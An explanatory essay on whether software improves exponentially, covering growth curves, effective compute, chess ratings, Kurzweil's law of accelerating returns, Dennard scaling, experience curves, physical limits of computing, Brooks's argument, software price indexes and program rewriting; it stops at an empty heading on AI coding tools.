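# Does software improve exponentially, and what limits it?

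## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Computer hardware has improved at a steady percentage rate for more than half a century. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (microscopic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. This happened because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. A program is a list of instructions, so no comparable physical change makes it better each year. Programs do improve, though, and many forecasts of AI assume that they improve exponentially, as chips did. It is unclear what would cause such growth or what would end it.

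The question became pressing as transistors began to shrink more slowly. Leiserson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, noted that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller and looked to software, algorithms and chip design for further gains. They expected these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns, rather than a second Moore's law.

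The past record makes this more puzzling, because algorithms (the step-by-step methods that programs carry out) seem to have improved about as fast as hardware. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson found this odd, since huge companies make chips and scattered specialists make algorithms. Many digital technologies improve more slowly, so the shared pace can't be explained just by engineers being able to reason formally about digital technologies. The explanation that best fit what he had heard from the field was that there are always good ideas for algorithms left to try, and cheaper computers let people try more of them. A variant is that people already knew the better algorithms but had to wait for computers large enough to make them worthwhile. On either explanation, software improves because chips do, and its progress should slow when theirs does.

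### Shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. Such growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a constant. Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Under a power law, doubling one quantity always multiplies another by the same factor. If the first quantity is time, the second keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. S-shaped growth looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time.

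The examples below all start at 1.

| Shape | Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 1 each year | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Power law | (years + 1)² | 4 | 9 | 36 | 121 |
| S-shaped | nearly doubles each year at first; ceiling of 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 24 | 91 |
| Exponential | doubles each year | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Faster than exponential | one doubling in the first year, then 10% more doublings each year | 2 | 4.3 | 69 | about 62,800 |

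After two years, the values in the last three rows are 3.9, 4 and 4.3, and ordinary measurement error would hide differences that small. A short record therefore cannot show that growth is exponential, however well an exponential curve fits it.

Some sources give an annual growth factor and others a doubling time. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log (annual factor), so a quantity that triples every year doubles every 7.6 months, and one that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year. Exponential growth can be fast or slow. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing in 2018 for Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gave the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but takes 70 years to double.

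### What grows when software grows

People who say that software improves exponentially may have any of four things in mind, and these need not move together.

Software improvement can mean greater efficiency at a fixed task, where the same result takes less computation. It can also mean greater capability with fixed resources, where the same computation gives a better result. The two can improve at different rates. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that its model may describe a world in which better methods reduce the computation needed for old abilities faster than they create new ones. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, suspected the reverse. They argued that enlarging an earlier game-playing system until it matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could easily have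 taken 1,000 times as much computation or more, and that a record beginning with AlphaGo misses that gain. The factor is a guess, because nobody ran the enlarged system.

A third meaning of improvement is a lower price, but much of what lowers the price is not software. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train a model to one standard of image recognition had fallen tenfold. Meanwhile, entrants in a public competition had cut the price of reaching that standard 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. The drop in price also reflects better chips, cheaper rented computers and fuller use of each machine.

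Finally, one can count ideas or programs, but the count may grow differently from the improvement it produces. If a field finds one new idea a year, and each idea multiplies the efficiency of programs by 1.5, the number of ideas grows linearly while efficiency grows exponentially, reaching about 58 times the starting level after ten years. Conversely, the number of programs in the world could double every year without any new program being better than the earlier ones.

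AI researchers combine efficiency and capability in a single measure called effective compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a computation, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Software progress means getting the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute, through better algorithms or better data. Algorithmic progress is the part that comes from better algorithms alone. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI, illustrates software progress with a graph of a model's capability against its training compute. Better software moves the whole line to the left by a factor called the compute efficiency gain. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by that gain since a chosen base year.

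Suppose that training a model to pass a certain exam takes 10²⁴ FLOP in the base year, and that two years later better software does it with 10²³. The compute efficiency gain is 10. If a company then uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is how much the old software would need to get the same result. This is 50 times the original 10²⁴ FLOP, with a factor of 5 coming from hardware and spending and a factor of 10 from software.

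Hernandez and Brown did this calculation for 2012 to 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and training an image classifier to the standard of 2012 had become 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two, they estimated a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and their caution is justified because the estimate applies a gain from one image task to much larger systems that played games and processed language. They thought the 25-fold efficiency gain was probably an underestimate.

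The multiplication also assumes that an improvement cuts compute by the same factor at every scale, which may not be true. *GATE* gives the example of an innovation that cuts compute by a factor of two for a model with 10⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by a factor of ten for one with 10¹⁵. After such an innovation, measured efficiency can keep rising for years because companies train larger models, so a single discovery would look like a steady flow of new ideas.

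### Chess: one history, two shapes

Chess programs have a longer record than almost any other software, and it shows how much the shape of growth depends on the measure. Chess players' Elo ratings predict their results, so a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% in games between them. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and the computing power they used. Computing power grew exponentially, by 38% a year, while ratings grew linearly, by 37.6 points a year. Ratings were about 242 points higher for each tenfold increase in computing power. An earlier record in Hans Moravec's *Robot* (1998) gives a similar figure. From 1956 to 1997, the best rating rose from 800 to over 2700 while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold,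 or about 270 points for each tenfold increase.

The way a program searches explains much of this. If each side always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Each further move takes ten times the work, so a program needs ten times the computing power to look one move further ahead. Exponential growth in computing power produced linear improvement in chess, whereas it would have produced exponential improvement under the power law that economists usually assume between inputs and outputs.

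Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power and the other 12% to everything else, including better algorithms. The 88% probably overstates the effect of hardware. Programmers improved their methods during the same decades that computers got faster, so in a statistical fit, gains from better methods can easily be counted as gains from computing power.

Whether a chess program's improvement looks linear or exponential depends on the rating scale. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Felten, Princeton CITP, 2018) points out that exponentiating the Elo rating gives a second rating that makes identical predictions and grows exponentially, and that the same can be done to any linear measure. Felten preferred the ordinary rating as more natural, partly because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes of equal width, 200 points each. That is reasonable but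 not decisive, because odds are also a natural thing for chess players to care about. Under Elo's formula, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 37.6 points a year improves a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 24% a year. FLOP, seconds and dollars leave less room for this argument because people spend them directly.

Neither rating can rise forever, because no program can do better than perfect play. In January 2018 Felten cited research that put the rating of perfect play at around 3600, and he expected the curve to flatten within a few years. The best program had reached 3547 by 2021. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses an estimate of roughly 4000. The maximum rating is therefore uncertain by several hundred points.

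### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued for decades that computing improves exponentially for a reason more general than shrinking transistors. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, held that each generation of a technology supplies the tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. His simplest model assumes that the power of computers is proportional to the knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to their power. The knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to its current amount, which makes its growth exponential.

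The conclusion depends on the second assumption. In his earlier post for Princeton CITP, Felten kept the feedback loop but changed the returns. He supposed that designing better machines is like chess, so that a machine's contribution grows only with the logarithm of its ability. Ability at time T then grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. A feedback loop alone therefore does not determine the shape of growth, which also depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and that has to be measured.

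Kurzweil did have measurements for hardware. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that growth was faster than exponential and attributed this to spending on computing, which was also growing exponentially. His later figures don't support the acceleration. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001.

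Kurzweil did not think that any single method could sustain exponential growth. In his account, each method follows an S-curve, and engineers move to another when it nears its limit. Computing went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits, and together these S-curves made one long exponential. This is a fair description of the past, but it works as a forecast only if the next method arrives in time. Kurzweil accepted this condition in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, where he said that extending an exponential is valid only if the methods to sustain it are available and will not run into their own limits.

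Cars and aeroplanes do not double in performance every year or two. In an exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, Kurzweil answered that the exponential trend applies specifically to processing and moving information. He thought transport had stalled because communication now meets many of the needs that travel once did. He has also argued that a computation or a message needs so little matter and energy that the physical limits are far away. But he defines information technology broadly. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* he counted nanotechnology as an information technology, and at a 2005 talk for the Long Now Foundation he said that information technology "is encompassing everything". If a field can count as an information technology once it starts growing fast, the law becomes very hard to test.

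Software should fall inside the category on any definition, and critics aimed their strongest objections at it. Lanier accepted that memory and processor speed had grown but saw no comparable improvement in the quality of programs, which he found brittle and unwieldy. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later made a related objection. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the scientific understanding behind that software will not grow exponentially.

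Kurzweil agreed that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected researchers to get the missing software by copying the human brain's methods in detail within thirty years. He also denied that software was standing still. He compared two speech-recognition packages in Edge's *One Half an Argument*: one from 1985 that cost $5,000 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and a later one that cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and was far more accurate. However, the newer program ran on much faster computers and sold to many more customers, so the fall in price doesn't reflect better software alone.

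His other evidence was the productivity of programmers, which he estimated doubles about every six years, compared with every year for processors. He based this estimate on his own experience that three or four people now did in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If "a few months" means three, productivity rose roughly fourteenfold, or doubled every six and a half years, which is close to his estimate. But he compared only two dates, which is too few to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth.

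## Cost records of chips and other physical technologies

Chips became exponentially cheaper because a transistor improves in several ways at once when it shrinks. According to The Technium, a blog by the writer Kevin Kelly, the engineer Douglas Engelbart presented this idea at a conference in 1960 with Gordon Moore in the audience. In 1974 the idea became a set of exact rules.

In a transistor, the voltage on a part called the gate switches the current through a channel beneath it on or off. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to make the switch smaller without changing how it works. An engineer divides every length and voltage by the same factor and raises the concentration of impurities in the silicon to match. The electric field inside the device stays the same, because a field is voltage divided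 by distance. To check this, they built transistors in two sizes, one five times smaller than the other. The two behaved nearly identically in electrical tests once they allowed for the factor of five.

Chipmakers usually shrank lengths on a chip to about 0.7 of their previous size in each generation. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains the consequences of such a step, which the table shows.

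| Quantity | New value (old value = 1) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.7 |
| Switching delay | 0.7 | a smaller switch works faster |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | 0.7 | shorter wires and smaller gates |
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | capacitance × voltage², or 0.7 × 0.7² |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | energy per switch ÷ delay |
| Power per unit area | 1 | half the power on half the area |

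With each step, twice as many transistors fit on a chip that costs about as much to make as before, they run about 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gets no hotter. Because the new chip was no harder to cool than the old one, engineers could repeat the step. Ten steps give more than a thousand times as many transistors and a clock about 35 times as fast.

These rules give the gain from each shrink, but they don't explain why the shrinks came at regular intervals. Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, plotted chips made between 1959 and 1965 and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, from 64 in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975. The prediction held, and he then lengthened the doubling time to two years. The usual explanation is that the whole industry adopted his forecast as a target. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that this isn't enough, because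 other industries would also like to double their performance every two years and can't. It instead attributes the doubling to the fact that a chip consists of a huge number of identical parts, so doubling the parts doubles the computing steps it can perform.

Keeping to the schedule was also expensive. *The real cost of sequencing* describes both Moore's law and Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. The industry's research effort grew as well.

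### The end of Dennard scaling

Dennard and his colleagues had already identified leakage as the weak point. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage rises exponentially as the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, is lowered. The steepness of that rise depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so engineers could shrink everything except the threshold voltage. A worked example in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, shows that raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts cuts leakage a hundredfold. Lowering it by the same amount would increase leakage a hundredfold, and modern chips run on only about one volt or less.

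From the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s onward, supply voltages barely fell. At a fixed voltage, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size cuts the energy per switch to 0.7 times its previous value, instead of the 0.34 times it would reach if the voltage fell in proportion. Running the clock 1.4 times as fast cancels this saving, so each transistor draws as much power as before on half the area, and the heat per unit area doubles. Even at the same clock speed, the heat per unit area rises by about 43%.

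Designers had little room left for extra heat. Real chips had never followed the rules exactly. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen 30-fold over about two decades, partly because designers doubled clock speeds each generation, while the rules allowed only a 1.4-fold increase. Clock speeds rose from 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz. Algorithmica's *Modern Hardware* dates the break to between 2005 and 2007. Since then, designers have used extra transistors to do more work in each cycle, with several processors on a chip, wider arithmetic units and circuits built for one kind of task.

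Transistors are still shrinking, but each step brings much smaller gains than before. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its N2 process in 2025 and plans to start production of the next full generation, A14, in 2028. It expects A14 to fit a little over 20% more logic into the same area, a gain of about 6% a year, compared with 41% under Moore's law. It also expects A14 to run up to 15% faster at the same power or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. A Dennard step doubled the density and gave both higher speed and lower power per transistor. Semiconductor Engineering (2026) reports that the intermediate A16 process has been delayed from late 2026 to 2027.

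Yet the performance per dollar of AI chips is still rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That period is only twelve quarters, and most of the growth came from one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But growth over a longer period was also about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in roughly nine years.

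Much of this gain comes from design. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the growth to rising transistor counts, better manufacturing and specialisation for AI, with further gains from shorter number formats and from circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. Specialisation probably cannot continue indefinitely, because a chip that does little except multiply matrices has little left to remove. The total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and higher spending explains more of that growth than improved performance per dollar does.

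### Wright's law and Moore's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested whether exponential improvement is unique to computers. They used cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy, hardware and beer, with each record covering between 10 and 39 years. For each technology, they fitted six formulas to the data up to a past date and compared each formula's forecast with what happened next.

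The two most relevant of these are Moore's law and Wright's law. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

The reason is algebraic, as the economist Devendra Sahal had pointed out decades earlier. Suppose cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), where t is time. Eliminating t leaves cost proportional to production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. For example, if production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, then cost falls by about 10.6% every year and both laws fit perfectly. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially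 in almost every case.

So a smooth exponential fall in cost might come from exponential growth in production, and it would end when production stopped growing that way. We can't tell from the records whether this is true, because production rarely fell in any of them. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and that the two laws mostly erred in the same direction. Wartime offers a better test, since governments then increase production for reasons unrelated to cost. A study of military products in the Second World War, which Singh, Triulzi and Magee cite in work described below, attributed about half of the fall in cost to growing experience and half to the passage of time.

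Nagy and his colleagues concluded that information technologies differ from others only in how fast they improve. Gas pipelines and beer follow the same kind of curve, but more slowly. The evidence for the shape of that curve is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because some of the exponential fits were rather poor, the records were short, and none of the six formulas allowed for costs levelling off at a floor.

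### Rates of improvement compared

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with a similar collection of 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. The table gives some of their rates as percentages.

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
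|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | 8% | 9 years |
| PVC plastic | 23 | 7% | 10 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | 3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

Farmer and Lafond modeled these costs as random walks with drift. In this model, cost tends to fall by a certain percentage each year, but each year's surprise is permanent, so cost does not tend to return to its old trend line after a bad year. The technologies that improved fastest also had the most erratic records. For DNA sequencing, the typical yearly deviation was as large as the average yearly improvement, so a constant percentage rate is only a loose description of its record.

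Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that the success of chips has given people false expectations about everything else. American maize yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, the efficiency of steam turbines rose by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Intercontinental travel sped up by 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and has hardly sped up since. A forecast made in 1958 by extrapolating those nearly six decades of apparently exponential growth would have been wrong.

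This doesn't really contradict Nagy's result, since slow growth can also be exponential. Smil also mostly measures physical performance, which is close to its limits (a turbine can't turn more than 100% of its heat into electricity), while the cost studies measure prices, which have further to fall.

Neither approach covers software well, because few people have measured its performance over long periods. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to fill the gap with patents. They sorted about five million US patents into 1,757 technologies and measured how central each technology's patents were in the citation network. Earlier work on 30 technologies with known improvement rates had found a correlation of 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of the rate, so they used centrality to predict the other technologies' rates. The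 predicted rates averaged 19% a year, and 83% of technologies were below 25%. The 20 fastest all involved software. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports that the predicted rates in the paper's final version ranged from 2% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 216% for a class of systems for exchanging information.

This is a prediction about software, not a measurement of it. The method assumes that every technology improves exponentially and predicts only the rate. The predicted rate is also very sensitive to centrality at the top of its 0-to-1 scale, since an increase of 0.1 multiplies the rate by about 1.9. The predictions can also be far off. Singh and colleagues predicted 19.5% a year for magnetic information storage, but in the hard-disk record in the table above, storage per dollar grew by about 79% a year. The periods and measures differ, though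 probably not by enough to explain a gap that large. The patents do suggest that software draws on, and feeds into, an unusually wide range of other inventions.

### Why the rates differ

Part of the explanation is that few products gain from being small. A transistor only has to show whether it is on or off, and a tiny current does that as well as a large one. A car has to carry people and a steel beam has to hold up a floor, so neither can shrink by 30% every two years. DNA sequencing also fits, although it is chemistry, because the customer wants the sequence, not the molecules, so the machine can work with ever smaller samples.

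Another explanation is the number of parts that affect one another. McNerney and colleagues modelled this in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009). In their model, an inventor redesigns a component, which also changes every component connected to it, and keeps the new design only if the total cost falls. As a design gets better, a random change is less likely to improve it, and less likely still if several parts have to turn out well together.

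Let c be the cost, n the number of attempts, d the number of parts that change together and γ the difficulty of improving a single part. The chance that an attempt succeeds is proportional to c^(dγ), and a success reduces the cost by an amount proportional to c. So each attempt lowers the cost by an average amount proportional to c^(dγ+1), and after many attempts the cost is proportional to n^(−1/(dγ)). If γ = 1, making ten times as many attempts cuts the cost to a tenth when parts change one at a time, but only to about half when three parts change together.

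This is a power law in the number of attempts, so it becomes an exponential in time only if the number of attempts grows exponentially. Basnet and Magee, in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), instead derive the exponential by assuming that inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so that a larger stock of ideas produces new ideas faster. All technologies draw on this stock, but in the model they improve at different rates because some products have more interacting parts and because performance changes with size in different ways. Modular designs improve faster in both models, but only the first model needs ever more effort to produce an exponential.

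Materials and energy can also limit how far a price falls. Suppose a product costs $100. Of that, $20 pays for a raw material whose price never changes, and the other $80 falls by 20% a year. The total falls by 16% in the first year, by about 6% in the eleventh and by less than 1% in the twenty-first. On a chart, the decline would look exponential for the first few years. Coal is an extreme case because fuel is most of what the buyer pays for. Adjusted for inflation, it costs about what it did in 1890, according to Farmer and Lafond.

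Solar cells are an exception to the simple rule suggested so far, that information improves exponentially and matter does not. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, a 2,330-fold fall after inflation. Solar cells handle energy, so they cannot shrink as transistors do. Full sunlight brings about a kilowatt to each square metre, so even a perfect one-watt cell needs ten square centimetres. But manufacturers could use thinner silicon, waste less of it and get more electricity from each cell, which lowered the minimum material cost per watt. Material costs still mattered at times. Nagy and colleagues noted that solar costs had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive. The mounting, wiring and other equipment around the panels also fell in price more slowly than the panels did.

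The patent method predicts 13.3% annual improvement in performance for the technology class that includes lithium-ion batteries, faster than more than 60% of all technologies. This is weaker evidence than the solar figures because it is a prediction about performance rather than a price record.

Whether a technology deals in matter or information is therefore a poor predictor of whether it improves exponentially, but a rather better predictor of how fast. Solar modules took about seven years to halve in cost, and transistors took 1.4 years. It is more useful to ask how much matter or energy the buyer ultimately needs. Someone buying electricity needs a fixed number of joules, but the energy used for a calculation can fall a very long way because the buyer needs only the answer.

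### The physical limits of computing

The energy a computation uses can't fall to zero on an ordinary computer, because erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum, called Landauer's limit, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

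*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit arithmetic operation on a modern chip, roughly 52 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But an operation may erase many bits, and if it erased a thousand, the gap would be about 52,000-fold. At the rate in Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), closing the gap would take about 53 years if each operation erases one bit and 32 years if it erases a thousand.

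*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gave an earlier estimate of 15 to 60 years. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many bits a chip discards. The estimate assumed that computations per unit of energy would keep doubling every 1.57 years, the average from 1946 to 2009. But Koomey (2015), in *Efficiency's brief reprieve*, found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, the date would be considerably later.

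Other obstacles will probably come first. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms. The article in Communications of the ACM cites a calculation that transistors could shrink to the Compton wavelength of the electron by about 2036, but that length is roughly a hundredth of the width of a silicon atom. Moving data also uses a lot of energy. Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, and fetching a 16-bit number uses over 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic done on it.

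Landauer's limit applies only when a computer discards information. In theory, a reversible computer, whose inputs can always be worked out from its outputs, could avoid the limit because it would not have to discard any. Physicists know of no fundamental minimum energy for such a machine.

Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for each erased bit, not for each task. On any given chip, a program that needs fewer operations uses less energy. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2005 that reformulating a problem or changing the algorithm could change the power a task needs by orders of magnitude, more than any other method they knew of.

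## Prices and productivity in software

Copying a program costs almost nothing, unlike making another chip or solar panel. Nearly all the cost of software lies in writing the first copy. Cheap copying is a one-time saving that can't by itself keep prices falling exponentially, because it doesn't make the next program cheaper to write. It doesn't make the next program better, either.

### Brooks's argument

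*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) makes the classic case against exponential growth in software. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, was answering people who wanted software costs to fall as fast as hardware costs. He thought hardware was the anomaly, because its price-performance had improved a millionfold in 30 years, or 58% a year, and no other technology had done that.

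Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as an awkward language or a long wait for the machine. The essential difficulty is deciding exactly what the program should do and how its parts fit together. If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of programmers' time, removing them multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*). When the share is a half, output doubles. A tenfold gain requires a share of nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that the share was still that high. High-level languages, which spare programmers from writing machine instructions, had already raised productivity at least fivefold. He expected less from later tools because fewer accidental difficulties remained.

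He also argued that the essential part stays hard because a program, unlike a chip, doesn't grow by repeating identical parts. When programmers find two similar parts, they merge them into one subroutine. A program twice as large therefore has about twice as many different parts, and the number of ways they can interact more than doubles. In McNerney's model of design complexity, such products improve slowly, but the patent study by Singh and colleagues put software among the fastest-improving technologies.

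Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, but he expected many smaller improvements to add up to a factor of ten. If that took twenty years, growth would be 12% a year, so his essay is compatible with a slow exponential.

Brad Cox, who created the programming language Objective-C, replied in 1990 that programmers could assemble software from interchangeable components, as manufacturers do with physical goods. The computer scientist David Harel imagined Brooks's essay appearing in 1952, when it would have been badly wrong, and questioned whether anyone can separate essential difficulties from accidental ones. Brooks answered that accidental difficulties had dominated in the 1950s but no longer did. According to *The mythical silver bullet*, he reviewed his own prediction in 1995 and concluded that it had held.

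As a partial solution, Brooks suggested buying programs instead of writing them. If *n* customers use the same program, its developers are in effect *n* times as productive. Productivity can then grow exponentially for as long as the number of customers does, but eventually there are no new customers left.

In 1998 a columnist writing for the microprocessor industry went further than Brooks and claimed that nothing in software improves exponentially. Programming tools were improving only slowly, the columnist wrote, and the rest depended on human creativity. The column included no measurements.

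### Official price indexes

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* tracks what American businesses pay, with 2017 prices set at 100. Its software index fell from 217 in 1959 to 88 in 2025, or 1.4% a year. The bureau's index for computers fell from about 814,000 to 104 over the same period, or 12.7% a year. Adjusting for general inflation would make both declines steeper. The decline in software prices wasn't steady, as they rose by 23% between 1972 and 1982.

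The average combines kinds of software that differ greatly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* covers packaged programs, and another of the bureau's series covers programs that businesses write for themselves.

| Product | 1985 | 2024 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | 3,847 | 102 | −8.9% |
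| Packaged software | 756 | 91 | −5.3% |
| All software | 203 | 90 | −2.1% |
| Software that businesses write for themselves | 110 | 89 | −0.5% |

Packaged software became cheaper about ten times as fast as software written in-house, as one would expect from Brooks's point about shared development costs. But the fall in packaged software prices slowed from 9.7% a year before 1998 to 3.0% a year afterward.

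The in-house figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody sells these programs and they have no market price. Statisticians estimate one largely from programmers' wages and other costs, with an adjustment for productivity. The series is therefore nearly flat partly because they assume that programmers' productivity grows slowly, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

Software prices are also harder to adjust for quality than computer prices, because it is hard to say how much better one version of a word processor is than the last. *BEA Deflators for Information & Communications Tech. Goods & Services* describes how official computer prices include these adjustments, so a better machine at the same price counts as a price cut.

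The comparison also reversed between 2010 and 2025, when software prices fell by 22% in total and computer prices by only 4%. The official computer index probably misses a good deal of improvement, at least in AI chips, whose performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year. The price figures are therefore weak evidence that software has improved faster than hardware.

It is too early to look for the effect of AI coding tools in these figures. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series, software prices rose at an annual rate of 7.1% in the third quarter of 2025 and fell at a rate of 11.7% in the first quarter of 2026.

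### Wirth's law and the gains from rewriting

Users often feel that their computers never get faster. In 1995 Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, popularised the remark, now called Wirth's law, that software gets slower more quickly than hardware gets faster. For example, if processors double in speed every two years, but the version of a program released two years later executes 2.2 times as many instructions to do the same job, a user who upgrades both waits 10% longer.

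Software wastes computing power because programmers' time is expensive and computer time is cheap. A developer can finish sooner by building on general-purpose code that does far more than the job needs, and each faster generation of chips makes the waste less noticeable. Wirth's law, that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, is a complaint, not a measured regularity like Moore's law. The waste isn't always a mistake. Brooks noted that critics in the 1960s had attacked operating systems for using so much memory and processing time, but he thought they had turned out to be an excellent use of both.

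The waste leaves room for enormous speed-ups. Leiserson and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2020 paper by multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. They began with a simple program in Python, which is easy to write but slow to run, and rewrote it step by step to run faster on the same 18-core computer.

| Version | Running time | Speed-up over the first version |
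|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | 1 |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11 |
| C | 9 minutes | 47 |
| C, using all 18 cores | 70 seconds | 366 |
| Reordered so that data stays in fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 6,727 |
| Compiled to handle several numbers per instruction | 1.1 seconds | 23,224 |
| Special processor instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 62,806 |

The total speed-up equals about sixteen doublings, or 32 years of Moore's law. Nobody can repeat it on the same program, because the last version already ran at about 40% of the computer's maximum arithmetic speed. A perfect rewrite could gain at most another factor of 2.5 unless someone found a method that needs fewer operations.

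All seven versions of the matrix multiplication program perform the same 137 billion or so multiplications and additions. A measure of software progress that counted only those operations would show no improvement, even though the fastest version runs more than 60,000 times faster than the slowest. Most programs would gain much less, because matrix multiplication is unusually regular and so is easy to spread over many cores. An industry that rewrote its programs one after another could report steady gains for years, but those gains would come from removing a fixed amount of inefficiency.

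### AI coding tools

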